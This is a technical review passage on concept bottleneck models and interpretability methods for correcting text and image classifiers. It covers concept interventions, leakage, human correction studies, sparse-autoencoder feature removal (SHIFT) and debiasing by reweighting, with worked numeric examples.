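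With joint training, adding the bottleneck reduced accuracy only slightly. On CEBaB, an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa predicted the right rating for 71.4% of the reviews, compared with 71.0% for RoBERTa with a bottleneck. For BERT, the figures were 68.8% and 67.3%.

### Machine-made concepts and concept embeddings

Tan and colleagues also used ChatGPT to add and label concepts. They gave it their existing concepts and asked what else matters in judging a restaurant, and it suggested concepts such as price, cleanliness and waiting time. After seeing three examples labelled by people, ChatGPT labelled each concept in each review as positive, negative or unknown. Its accuracy on the four original CEBaB concepts ranged from 69% for ambiance to 79% for service, and on the four film concepts from 61% to 73%.

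Labels this noisy can make a model less accurate. RoBERTa's concept accuracy on restaurant reviews fell from 96.1% to 91.5% when it learned from both human and machine labels, although the lower figure is for data with ten concepts instead of four. Accuracy rose to 96.3% with MixUp, which averages the representations, concept values and labels of two texts and trains the classifier on the result. This gives a single wrong label less influence.

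In some newer systems, a language model answers a fixed list of questions about a text, and a rule turns the answers into a decision. These systems have no separate concept layer, but Skirzyński and colleagues point out that they are also concept bottleneck models, with the questions as their concepts. A person can correct one answer and apply the rule again.

Another variant lets more information through. A concept embedding model, as Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, represents each concept by two lists of numbers instead of one activation. One list, v⁺, stands for the concept being present and the other, v⁻, for its being absent. The model estimates the probability p that the concept is present and passes on the mixture

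p × v⁺ + (1 − p) × v⁻

To intervene, a person sets p to 1 or 0. Both lists depend on the input, so they can contain details that the concept's name does not cover. These details usually make the predictions more accurate, but some of them remain after a correction.

### Changing one activation

In Tan and colleagues' classifier, an intervention has three steps:

1. A person compares the predicted concepts with the text and finds one that is wrong.
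2. The program replaces its activation with a typical value for the right answer. This is the 5th percentile of the concept's activations on the training texts for "negative", the 50th for "unknown" and the 95th for "positive".
3. The final layer recomputes the label from the new activation and the unchanged others.

The backbone does not have to process the text again, so the new label appears at once. The program uses percentiles rather than 0, 0.5 and 1 because the label layer learned from the classifier's own activations, which may never come close to 0 or 1.

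Whether the label changes depends on the weights. Take the Phoenix review, which the classifier gave five stars instead of four because it rated the noise as positive. Suppose that all four activations are 0.95 and that a simplified classifier computes the rating as

1 + 1.2 × food + 1.0 × service + 0.6 × ambiance + 1.4 × noise

and rounds it to the nearest star. The result is 4.99, or five stars. If a person sets noise to "unknown", which is an activation of 0.50 in this example, the rating falls to 4.36 and the label becomes four stars. A second classifier might have different weights and still give the review the same rating at first:

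| | Food | Service | Ambiance | Noise | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 4.99 | 4.36 |
| Second classifier | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 4.99 | 4.81 |

In the second classifier, the same correction leaves the label wrong. Even a noise activation of 0 would lower the rating only to 4.61. The person could get four stars by also marking the food as unknown, but then the record would contain a false concept value.

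The second set of weights is probably closer to reality, since Tan and colleagues found that food and ambiance had more weight than noise in their classifier. CEBaB's human raters took off 0.47 stars for the same change. Subtracting that amount here gives 4.52, which still rounds to five.

The percentiles can also be wrong for concepts that are rarely negative. Only 0.7% of the reviews in Tan and colleagues' enlarged dataset complain about cleanliness, while 92% do not mention it. If the activations rank the reviews correctly, the 5th percentile belongs to a review that does not mention cleanliness, so a person who marks the restaurant as dirty would enter a value that means "unknown". The same applies to location, menu variety and the waiting area, which are each negative in fewer than 5% of the reviews. The median activation of the training texts with the chosen label would be a safer value.

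Tan and colleagues tested interventions on the CEBaB data with ten concepts, using BERT and GPT-2 as backbones and an oracle that set concepts to their labelled values. Accuracy improved substantially as the oracle corrected more concepts. When they set concepts to random values instead, accuracy fell, but the drop was marginal with two wrong concepts, and MixUp reduced it further. Two wrong concepts out of ten is a mild test, however, since in a classifier with four concepts, two mistakes would affect half of what the label depends on.

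The oracle was sometimes wrong too, because many of its concept values came from ChatGPT. In one example, it corrected the concepts for waiting time and waiting area, which also corrected the rating. A person then had to fix another concept that ChatGPT had mislabelled.

### Why better concepts may not give better labels

Many labels are wrong even though the model predicted every concept correctly. On CEBaB, RoBERTa with a concept bottleneck got 96.1% of the concept values right. Each review has four concepts, so at most about 16% of the reviews can contain a wrong one. But the model gave 29% of the reviews the wrong rating, so in nearly half of these, and possibly more, a person would have had no concept to correct.

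Correcting a wrong concept may have no effect because the concept's weight is too low, as in the second classifier above. Skirzyński and colleagues measured this with computer-generated images of robots, sorted into two types by a rule the researchers had written about body parts, such as the shape of the feet. Their network could hardly detect whether a robot had knees. When they set the weight of that concept to zero, accuracy before any corrections went up, because the classifier no longer relied on a bad guess. But correcting every concept then added only one or two percentage points, compared with about eight with the original weight. A developer who looks only at accuracy before corrections could therefore make a classifier much harder to correct without noticing.

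The concept that matters may also be missing from the list. A reviewer might praise the food and the service but give two stars because of the price. CEBaB's four concepts don't include price, so a person can't correct the classifier's rating without setting one of them to a false value.

In the robot experiment, a bottleneck with the seven concepts from the true rule improved from 84.5% to 92.0% when an oracle corrected its concepts, compared with 88% for an ordinary network. The researchers then gave the bottleneck a list of concepts that someone might draw up from a limited sample, with only six of the ten kinds of feet. Correcting these concepts raised accuracy from 77.6% to 85.7%, still below the ordinary network. The corrected classifier was right on 92% of the robots whose feet were on the list and 77% of the others. Singhi and colleagues found a more extreme case in photographs of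 celebrities, where eight concepts were so uninformative that accuracy stayed below 38% even after all of them had been corrected.

One remedy is to add unnamed variables, which can carry information that the concepts leave out. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) on animal photographs, using only 9 of the usual 85 concepts. A bottleneck that passed on only yes-or-no concept values reached 68.2% accuracy, and one with 20 unnamed variables reached 91.8%.

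The classifier may then rely on the unnamed variables instead of the named concepts. When Marcou and colleagues increased the number of unnamed variables to 500 on bird photographs, correcting the concepts hardly changed the accuracy. They solved the problem by adding a loss term that penalises the classifier during training if it predicts the wrong label when all the named concepts have their true values.

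#### Leakage

Named concepts can also carry unnamed information, which is called leakage. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as input information in the concept activations beyond their intended meaning. Suppose a classifier gives "service" an activation of 0.99 in five-star reviews and 0.85 in four-star reviews, although the reviewers praise the waiters equally. Both values mean "positive", but the label layer can use the difference to predict the rating. If a person sets the concept to its standard value for "positive", that difference is lost and the label may become wrong.

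A simple test for leakage is to round each concept's activation to yes or no. Rounding doesn't change which concepts the classifier judges to be present, so accuracy should stay about the same. Skirzyński and colleagues ran this test on robot images with machine-labelled concepts. Correcting every concept with an oracle had lowered the bottleneck's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, and rounding caused a similar drop. The classifier must have relied on differences between activations that had nothing to do with whether a concept was present. Interventions also lowered accuracy on two real datasets. A classifier can therefore score well with the machine-made concepts that make bottlenecks affordable, yet get worse when someone corrects it.

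Galliamov and colleagues cite earlier work by Andrei Margeloiu and others, who found that joint and sequential training put more extra information into the concepts than independent training does. But independent training can lower accuracy. In Galliamov and colleagues' results on bird photographs, a standard bottleneck reached 70.8% accuracy with joint training and 63.9% with independent training. They propose penalizing the amount of information the concepts carry about the input, which raised accuracy to 72.7% with joint training and 64.3% with independent training. They report that the penalty also reduced leakage and made interventions more effective.

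Leakage may well have affected joint training's good scores on reviews, which Tan and colleagues attribute to the backbone's ability to learn concepts and labels together. But their results with the oracle suggest that any leakage was not severe enough to cancel the benefit of corrections. The rounding test would be an easy way to check for leakage.

### When people make the corrections

Unlike an oracle, people make mistakes and like to experiment. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies with people, both on images. In one, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology decided whether each of ten photographs showed a melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They could see the model's diagnosis and its estimate for each of 22 clinical concepts, and could change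 each estimate with a slider. In the other, 104 people, most of them university staff or students, played blackjack with a model that read the cards from a picture and suggested moves. Half of them had sliders. Some used a model with 98.9% accuracy, and others used one deliberately weakened to 81.3%.

In the skin study and with the weaker blackjack model, people's changes generally kept the concepts as accurate or made them more accurate. Only the weaker blackjack model's final predictions improved. In the skin study, the final predictions stayed about as accurate with up to three changes and tended to get worse with more. Doctors who used the sliders were right on 78.6% of the images, and those who didn't were right on 78.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

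Furby and colleagues conclude that the models weigh the concepts differently from people. That is likely, but the numbers are small. Seven of the doctors made 93 slider changes in total, and only 14 of these altered the model's diagnosis. Many changes were also not meant as corrections. Furby and colleagues classify 45 of the 93, and 160 of 243 in the blackjack study, as adjustments that people made when they were unsure or wanted to see what would happen. People also chose when to use the sliders, and may have done so on the harder cases. The studies therefore give a realistic picture of how people use such controls, but they do not isolate the effect of careful corrections.

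Showing people the concepts helped even without sliders. With the accurate blackjack model, players chose the best move 84.6% of the time when they saw only the suggested move, and 91.0% of the time when they also saw the concepts. With the weaker model, seeing the concepts raised the rate from 78.1% to 81.4%. A reviewer of text classifications might also benefit, for example by noticing that the classifier has given a noise rating to a review that never mentions noise.

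There is some encouraging evidence from text. Furby and colleagues describe a 2023 system by Mysore and others that recommends documents based on a list of concepts for each user. When people edited their lists, the recommendations became 20% to 47% more accurate. But people know their own interests, so correcting those lists is easier than judging what a stranger's review implies about the ambiance.

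### Which concept to correct first

Checking four concepts takes little time, but some classifiers have over a hundred. Singhi and colleagues report that a standard bottleneck for bird photographs needed an average of 13 corrections per image to raise its accuracy from about 68% to 90%. They checked the most uncertain concept first (the one whose probability was closest to 0.5), which worked much better than a random order.

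This rule needs adapting for reviews because, with three possible values on a single scale, an activation of 0.5 may mean that the review clearly doesn't mention the concept. The uncertain activations lie on the borders between "unknown" and the other two values. The rule also misses confident errors, such as a noise activation of 0.95 in the Phoenix review.

A program can instead start with the concepts that would change the label. In the second classifier of the rating example, changing one concept from positive to unknown lowers the rating by 0.72 for food, 0.59 for service, 0.41 for ambiance and 0.18 for noise. The rating must fall by at least 0.49 to reach four stars, so a reviewer who cares only about the label could check just food and service.

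Skirzyński and colleagues used an order of this kind for their robot images. The table shows the accuracy of the bottleneck with the seven true concepts, in percent, depending on who made the corrections:

| Who corrects | No corrections | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All uncertain concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 84.5 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| Simulated expert, right 80% of the time | 84.5 | 88.6 | 86.6 | 86.0 |
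| Language model, right about 80% of the time | 84.5 | 83.9 | 83.5 | 83.6 |

The first correction achieved almost all that the oracle could. For the simulated expert, further corrections made the predictions worse, because they replaced concept values that the classifier had mostly got right with answers that were wrong one time in five. Correcting only the concepts one is sure about is therefore better than correcting all of them.

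The language model was as accurate as the simulated expert overall, but it didn't help because it did no better than chance at judging whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Before relying on a person or a model for corrections, a team should measure their accuracy on the concepts the classifier gets wrong, not just their average accuracy.

In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) tried a method for text that accounts for combinations of concepts. They trained a few small decision trees to imitate the part of the classifier that turns concepts into labels. For a given text, each tree identifies up to three concepts that act together, and the program ranks these groups by how differently they affect the competing labels. A person then checks the groups in that order.

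Three doctoral students labelled the concepts in a small set of misclassified news articles and restaurant reviews. With the trees, they needed fewer rounds of correction to get the right label, and there were fewer texts they could not correct. Ranking the concepts by weight multiplied by activation did worse than ordering them randomly. This casts some doubt on simple calculations like the one above for classifiers with many overlapping concepts, though the sample was small.

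One of the reviews praises the food, the service and the friendly staff but says that the music could have been quieter. Its correct rating is four stars, and the classifier predicted five. The trees identified three concepts behind the prediction: customer expectations, overall satisfaction and service quality. The review does not mention customer expectations, and reducing that concept's influence gave four stars after one round. The other methods did not find this correction. But the obvious reason for the missing star is the loud music, which was not among the three concepts, so the classifier may have reached four stars for a reason unrelated to the music.

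### Spreading one correction to related concepts

In a standard bottleneck, correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged, even though concepts are often correlated. A bird with a white belly is more likely to have white wings, and a diner who complains about the waiting time may also be unhappy with the service. Singhi and colleagues therefore trained a small additional network that takes the concepts after a correction and updates only those that nobody has checked. It learns from the same concept labels as the bottleneck, and a developer can add it to a classifier that has already been trained.

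On bird photographs, the classifier reached its best accuracy of 93.9% after about 16 corrections per image with the network and about 24 without it. On animal photographs, it reached 98% after 12 corrections with the network and 19 without it. The savings would be much smaller for restaurant reviews with four concepts, where a person can check all four in under a minute.

Marcou and colleagues spread corrections with a statistical formula instead. Their model estimates for each image how strongly the concepts and the unnamed variables vary together. For two variables, the rule is

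change in the other variable = (covariance / variance of the corrected concept) × change in the corrected concept

If the covariance of two concepts is 0.6 times the first one's variance, lowering the first one's score (its value before the model converts it into a probability) by 2 lowers the second one's by 1.2. The correction also changes the unnamed variables, so it removes more of the information that led to the wrong label. With only 22 of 112 bird concepts available, accuracy rose from 68% to over 90% after an oracle corrected all 22.

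Spreading a correction to other concepts can also introduce errors. In Marcou and colleagues' tests on animal photographs, the first few corrections slightly reduced the overall accuracy of the concepts. The same could happen with the Phoenix review. Noise and ambiance probably go together in most reviews, so marking the noise as unknown would also lower the ambiance value, although the annotators agreed that the ambiance was positive. If that value fell from 0.95 to 0.55, the second classifier's rating would drop from 4.81 to 4.45. The label would change to four stars, which is correct, but the ambiance value would now be wrong. In Singhi and colleagues' system, a person can prevent this by confirming the ambiance as positive, which means checking one more concept.

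### Corrections in words

A slider can't express everything a person knows about an error. *Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the label layer of an image classifier with a language model so that people could explain their corrections. An ordinary bottleneck first predicts the concepts and selects the most likely labels. The program then writes a prompt containing the names of the detected concepts, the candidate labels, a few solved examples and a description of each class. The language model outputs a label and an explanation. Neither the language model nor the bottleneck needs further training.

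In one example, the system mistook a crested auklet, a seabird, for a rhinoceros auklet. He and colleagues show three ways to correct it, each of which led to the right answer. The user can say that the eye is white and the bill orange-red, which corrects two concepts as a slider would. They can mention the forward-arching feather on the bird's head, which is not on the classifier's list of concepts. Or they can tell the model to compare the whole set of concepts with the examples rather than rely on one or two. The second is the most useful addition because it offers a way to deal with concepts missing from the list.

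The language model also improved the predictions before anyone made a correction. On bird photographs, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 81.5%, close to the 82.5% of a network without a bottleneck. On animals it rose from 92.3% to 96.4%, and on blood cells it stayed about the same.

The evidence on corrections given in words is weaker. For datasets without concept labels, He and colleagues replaced the user with a second language model that was shown the correct class. This second model could emphasise, remove or add one concept at a time, and within five such steps the system did better than standard bottlenecks trained on all the training data. But a model that knows the correct class can choose concepts that reveal it. In another test, the correction was a Wikipedia description of the right bird or animal with its name removed. In the bird experiments, the language model chose between only two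 candidate species, so any objection to its first answer implied the other, as in a two-label classification task.

He and colleagues tested only images. For a restaurant review, a user could write that the reviewer likes the music but says nothing about the noise level, and that a promise to come back doesn't imply five stars. This is close to correcting a prompted model with a rule, but the language model in a bottleneck receives only the list of concepts, not the review, so a person can check everything its answer depends on. However, the model can't use anything the list leaves out, and each prediction takes more computation than the simple sum it replaces.

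## Removing a misleading concept for all texts

If a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using short biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, it can get every training text right by recognising gender. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained such a classifier on real biographies, using a small language model called Pythia-70M. They tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. It predicted the right profession for 61.9% of them, and it predicted "professor" for a man or "nurse" for a woman in 87.4% of cases. These figures imply that it was right on 99.3% of the male professors and female nurses, but on only 24.5% of the female professors and male nurses.

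Correcting these errors one at a time would never end, because the classifier mislabels about 755 of every 1,000 biographies of female professors and male nurses and won't improve on new ones. Fine-tuning needs flagged cases, and the training data contain none because they include no female professors or male nurses. Changing concept values wouldn't help either. If the classifier had a concept called "woman", its value could be correct in every biography, and the mistake would be letting it affect the label.

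### Finding the features behind the predictions

To stop a classifier from using gender, a developer has to find out where the model represents it. Pythia-70M represents each word at each layer as a list of 512 numbers, and any one of these numbers tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the list as a sum of more specific features:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

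Here x is the model's representation, each v is a fixed list of 512 numbers that stands for one feature, and b is a constant. The activation f measures how strongly the feature is present. Training minimises the error plus a penalty on the activations, which leaves most of them at zero for any given word. Marks and colleagues used 32,768 features, 64 times the 512 numbers in the representation, and trained a separate autoencoder for each part of the model.

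People don't choose the features in advance. They work out what a feature means by reading the texts that activate it most. Some features have no clear meaning, but online workers rated the features considerably easier to interpret than single neurons. The autoencoders also miss some information, since the error term accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the representations.

Marks and colleagues then applied a method they call SHIFT, short for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming:

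1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's predictions on the training texts, and keep those with a large effect.
2. Have a person decide whether each of these features is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero for every text.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same training data.

The effect in step 1 is the change in the loss when a feature's activation drops to zero. Rerunning the model for each of the many thousands of features would take too long, so the program uses an approximation:

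effect ≈ (slope of the loss for that feature) × (0 − activation)

The method takes the slope at ten points between zero and the actual activation. This left 67 features. For each one, the researchers looked at the passages from a large collection of general text that activated it most, and at the words whose probability changed most when they removed it. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession. One of these made words associated with women more likely in biographies of women.

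The table shows the results in percent. The last two columns follow from the first two, because the four groups are the same size.

| Classifier | Prediction matches profession | Prediction matches gender | Right on male professors and female nurses | Right on female professors and male nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
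| Removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 95.1 | 91.1 |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0 | 49.4 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender 50% of the time. Removing the features brought the figure close to 50%, but it also produced newly broken cases, at least seven for every 100 male professors and female nurses. Retraining on the same one-sided data repaired some of them. The classifier didn't go back to relying on gender, presumably because little information about it was left to learn from. The final accuracy was as good as that of a classifier trained on balanced data, which SHIFT doesn't require.

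The human judgements also gave higher accuracy on the worst of the four groups than an automatic choice did. Marks and colleagues had a program pick the 55 features that mattered most for predicting gender, using gender labels that the person didn't have. Removing these features gave the same overall accuracy as the human choice, 88.5%, but accuracy on the worst group was 62.9%, compared with 76.0% for the human choice. Removing 55 single neurons, also chosen using the labels, gave an overall accuracy of only 75.5%.

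However, the researchers themselves judged the features, and they had built the dataset so that gender was the shortcut. Someone who didn't know what to look for might have kept more of the 55. The experiment also covers only two professions and a very small model. For a larger model, a developer would have to train suitable autoencoders if nobody has published any, which takes a lot of computing.

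### Automated tests of feature removal

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) turns SHIFT into an automated test called spurious correlation removal. The test starts with a classifier that has learned both the intended signal, such as profession, and a misleading one, such as gender. A program sets a few autoencoder features to zero and measures how much accuracy on the intended signal recovers. The researchers tried between 5 and 500 features and concentrated on 20, about as many as a person could check by hand. Because no person judges the features, the test measures how cleanly an autoencoder separates the two signals, not how well people can tell them apart.

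The researchers ran this test and seven others on more than 200 autoencoders of seven types. Matryoshka autoencoders were the best at removing misleading signals, but they did slightly worse than others on the usual measures of quality, which are how accurately an autoencoder reproduces the representation and how few features it needs. A developer who chose an autoencoder by those measures could therefore get one that is poor at removing misleading signals.

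What Karvonen and colleagues call absorption can make a feature hard to remove completely. A feature for words that start with S may respond to 95% of them but miss an arbitrary 5%, because other features respond to those words instead. Similarly, a feature for women might not respond to the word "mother" if "mother" has its own feature. Setting the feature for women to zero would then leave part of the gender signal in place.

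Simpler methods often do better. Karvonen and colleagues report that baselines without autoencoders did better on several of their eight tests. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported in 2025 that, for detecting harmful requests, classifiers built on autoencoder features generalised worse to new kinds of text than a plain linear classifier trained on the full representation. This finding is consistent with the SHIFT result, because a plain classifier learns from its labels, and the labels in the biography data can't distinguish gender from profession. But it suggests that a team with even a modest number of labelled counterexamples, such as biographies of male nurses, should try ordinary training first.

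### Changing the weight of a concept

A concept bottleneck model makes the edit much easier, because its concepts already have names and each has a weight for each label. Setting a concept's weight to zero changes the prediction for every later text that contains that concept. In the SHIFT experiment, a classifier based on a text's similarity to named concepts reached 83.3% on profession without any concepts being removed.

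Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2023), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested such edits on image classifiers. They convert a trained network into a concept bottleneck by finding, for each concept, the direction in the network's representation that best separates images with the concept from images without it. In most of their experiments, 50 pairs of images per concept were enough. These images can come from a different dataset, so nobody has to label concepts in the original training data.

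In one test, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, and none of the test photographs did. Across ten cases of this kind, accuracy averaged 65.6%. Setting the weight of the misleading concept to zero for the affected class raised it only to 68.6%, because the class now had a lower total weight than the others and the classifier predicted it too rarely. Scaling up the remaining weights to restore the total raised accuracy to 75.0%. For example, if "dog" had a weight of 4 for tables and two other concepts had weights of 3 and 1, those two would become 6 and 2. Fine-tuning on photographs of the new kind reached 85.9%, but it requires labelled photographs of that kind, whereas the edit needs no data.

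Yuksekgonul and colleagues also asked 30 volunteers, all machine learning practitioners or researchers, to edit nine image classifiers. For the class with the misleading object, each person saw the ten concepts with the highest weights and chose which to remove. They didn't see the accuracy until they had finished. On average they removed between three and four concepts in 34 seconds, and accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%. Removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%, and choosing them using the test labels raised it to 74.0%. Every participant improved the classifiers on average, though only eight improved all nine. These figures cover only the affected class, so they don't show whether the edits worsened predictions for the other classes.

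Edits have less effect in a hybrid version that adds the full representation back in to recover lost accuracy. When the researchers removed the known misleading concept and rescaled the weights, the hybrid gained about six points, compared with about nine for the non-hybrid version, probably because the unnamed part still contained information about the dog.

#### A price concept in restaurant reviews

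For text, the closest equivalent is in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024). ChatGPT proposed 248 concepts for classifying Yelp reviews as positive or negative, and a program estimated how well each concept fit each review by comparing their representations. The resulting classifier, built on RoBERTa, reached 98.1% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa.

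The researchers then removed the concept "overpriced", reasoning that people in different places have different ideas of what is expensive. One review, for example, praised the lobster tails but complained about the price. The classifier had labelled it negative, but after the edit labelled it positive because of the concepts "amazing flavors" and "generous portion sizes". The edit changed 2,726 test predictions from negative to positive. According to a separate language model, 2,162 of these reviews (79%) did complain about the price.

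Sun and colleagues don't report the accuracy after the edit, but it almost certainly fell. The standard Yelp test set has 38,000 reviews, and a classifier with 98.1% accuracy gets only about 740 of them wrong. If they used that classifier and the whole test set, then nearly 2,000 of the changed predictions, at the least, had been right according to the reviewers' ratings. Whether that is a loss depends on what the label is for. Someone who wants to know how good the food is may prefer the edited classifier, but keeping the price in is better for predicting whether the customer was satisfied.

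The way the classifier learned its concepts may explain why 21% of the changed reviews didn't clearly complain about the price. To clean up the estimated concept values, a program set each concept to zero in every training review with the opposite label. "Overpriced" was therefore zero in all positive reviews, including any that complained about the price. As a result, the learned "overpriced" concept partly represents "negative review", which is a form of leakage, and removing it also removes some information about general dissatisfaction.

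#### Turning concepts down instead of off

A developer can also reduce a concept's influence without removing it. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) applies this to a classifier of toxic online comments. Such classifiers often give a harmless comment a high toxicity score because it mentions a religion or sexual orientation. The classifier here, built on the language model ModernBERT, learns its own concepts without human labels. To reduce its sensitivity to identity words, the researchers kept all its parameters fixed and trained one multiplier, or gate, for each concept and label, plus a small correction to the constant:

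score = Σ (concept value × weight × gate) + constant

Each gate starts close to 1, and training adjusts it without a person choosing which concepts to turn down. The adjustments are meant to reduce false alarms on comments that mention an identity group and to keep the score stable when a program swaps one identity word for another, while keeping predictions close to the original ones.

The average change in the score after such a swap fell from 0.45 to 0.24, and F1 for toxic comments fell from 70.8 to 69.8. The effect on mistakes was mixed. When a harmless comment that mentions an identity group was paired with a toxic one that doesn't, the classifier gave the harmless comment the higher score in roughly 9.6% of pairs before the change and 6.6% after it. When only the toxic comment mentioned a group, this error rose from 3.0% to about 4.9% of pairs. The gates evidently also weakened signals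 that help to detect attacks on these groups. Ranjbar and colleagues describe the method as a way to control the classifier's sensitivity, and say that it doesn't eliminate bias.

### Why removal can fail

Removing a concept can leave an error in place or cause a new one. Suppose that a concept bottleneck model for biographies computes the score

2 × woman + 1.5 × women's organisation + 1 × patient care − 1.2

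where each concept is 1 if it is present and 0 if not, and predicts "nurse" if the score is above zero. These numbers are made up. Removing the concept "woman" has a different effect on each of three people:

| Biography | Score before | Score after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female professor | 0.8 | −1.2 | Corrected |
| Female professor, member of a women's organisation | 2.3 | 0.3 | Still wrong |
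| Female nurse who cares for patients | 1.8 | −0.2 | Newly broken |

The second prediction stays wrong because another concept carries the same signal. The third becomes wrong because the classifier had relied so heavily on gender that it gave patient care too little weight. Retraining without the concept "woman" would increase the weight of patient care, but it could also increase the weight of the women's organisation if the training data are still one-sided.

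Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, found both problems in image classifiers. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, contains pictures of water birds and land birds in which the background usually matches the bird. Six people looked through the concepts of two kinds of classifier and marked the ones that seemed irrelevant, such as "beach" or "forest". One was a post-hoc concept bottleneck with 10 to 30 concepts, and the other was PIP-Net, which uses 100 to 200 typical image patches as its concepts. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background:

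| | Post-hoc bottleneck | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8 | 71.9 |
| Concepts removed | 13.9 | 74.4 |
| Removed, then retrained normally | 33.2 | 72.5 |
| Removed, then retrained with CBDebug | 51.9 | 79.4 |

Removal alone made the post-hoc bottleneck much worse. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that it had too few other concepts to rely on. After normal retraining, "water" was among its most important concepts for water birds and "bamboo" among those for land birds, so it now relied on different backgrounds.

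CBDebug, their own method, uses the removed concepts to decide which training images matter most. It first records how strongly each image activates them. It then makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the labels, so that background and bird are no longer related, and trains a small classifier to tell the real combinations from the shuffled ones. If η is the estimated probability that a combination comes from the shuffled data, the image gets the weight

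weight = η / (1 − η)

Suppose that water birds on water and land birds on land each make up 45% of the images, and the two unusual combinations 5% each. In the shuffled data, each combination makes up 25%. A water bird on water then gets a weight of 25/45, or 0.56, and a water bird on land gets 25/5, or 5. With these weights, all four combinations count equally in training, and the background no longer helps to predict the bird. CBDebug also blends pictures of the removed concepts into images with low weights and keeps the images' original labels. For example, it might add bamboo to an image of a water bird on a lake.

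The gains varied a lot between runs. For the post-hoc bottleneck on Waterbirds, the standard deviation over the six sessions was 16 points. In that setting, weighting without blending did slightly better than the full method (55.6%). On a second dataset, MetaShift, CBDebug raised the worst-group accuracy of both classifiers by about five points.

Weighting needs at least a few counterexamples, so it can't solve the original biography problem, where the training data contain no female professors. The developer could create some artificially, for instance by swapping "he" and "she" in the training texts, which would be the textual equivalent of the blended images. Otherwise the developer has to remove the gender signal from the representation, as SHIFT does.

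Retraining a large model after every removal also takes time. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) therefore describes a way to estimate the parameters that retraining without the removed concepts would produce, and derives a bound on the estimate's error.

### Describing the problem in words

A user may notice a pattern in a classifier's errors that doesn't correspond to any of its concepts, or the classifier may not have concepts at all. Clarify (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024), a system for image classifiers, lets the user describe the pattern in words instead. It shows images of one class, with the correct predictions on one side and the wrong ones on the other, and the user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it". A model that compares images with text then sorts the images by how well they match the description, and the user sees a score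 for how well the description separates the errors from the correct predictions. If the score is low, the user can try other words.

The program then uses the description to divide the training images of that class into two groups and retrains the last layer of the classifier with the loss

loss = max(average loss on matching images, average loss on the others)

Ordinary training can produce a classifier with a low average loss that still does badly on a small group. With this formula, training always targets the group with the higher loss. If the losses are 0.2 and 1.5, for example, only the second affects training until it falls below the first.

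Lee and colleagues tested Clarify with 26 people without special expertise, who spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each of two datasets. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Blond hair, worst group | Blond hair, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.4 | 96.0 | 31.1 | 95.4 |
| After users' descriptions | 69.8 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 93.2 |

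On the task of recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, worst-group accuracy rose a lot while average accuracy fell only a little. (Giving both classes equal weight in training had already raised worst-group accuracy to 65.8%.) On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by 6 points while the average fell by 12, which few developers would accept unless errors on that group were especially harmful. The results also somewhat overstate what a developer could expect, because many users wrote several descriptions and Lee and colleagues counted only the one that gave each person the best worst-group accuracy. A developer would need group labels to identify that description.

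Many of the descriptions were useful, such as "forest" for water birds that the classifier had mistaken for land birds, but others, such as "a bird with no head", were not. Some participants noticed that the classifier often failed on "bleach blonds" and darker shades of blond, which wasn't a known problem with that dataset.

Lee and colleagues also used Clarify themselves on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found 31 patterns of error. For example, the classifier recognised sliding doors in buildings but not on cars. After retraining, average accuracy on the difficult images rose from 21.1% to 28.7%, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. The method should also work on text, since a language model can judge whether a review matches a description such as "praises the music", but the researchers didn't test this.

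### Tracing errors to the training texts

A misleading concept usually comes from the training data, so another approach is to find the texts responsible. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CLIF*, do this for concept bottleneck models with influence functions. An influence function estimates how the loss on one text would change if a given training text counted slightly more or less in training:

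influence = −(slopes for the test text) × H⁻¹ × (slopes for the training text)

The slopes show how the loss on each text changes with each parameter, and H describes how the slopes change. The influence is large if the losses on the two texts depend on the same parameters. Jin and Ren use a similar relation to predict forgetting. Estimating the influence takes much less computation than retraining the classifier without each text in turn, but the estimate can be unreliable for large neural networks.

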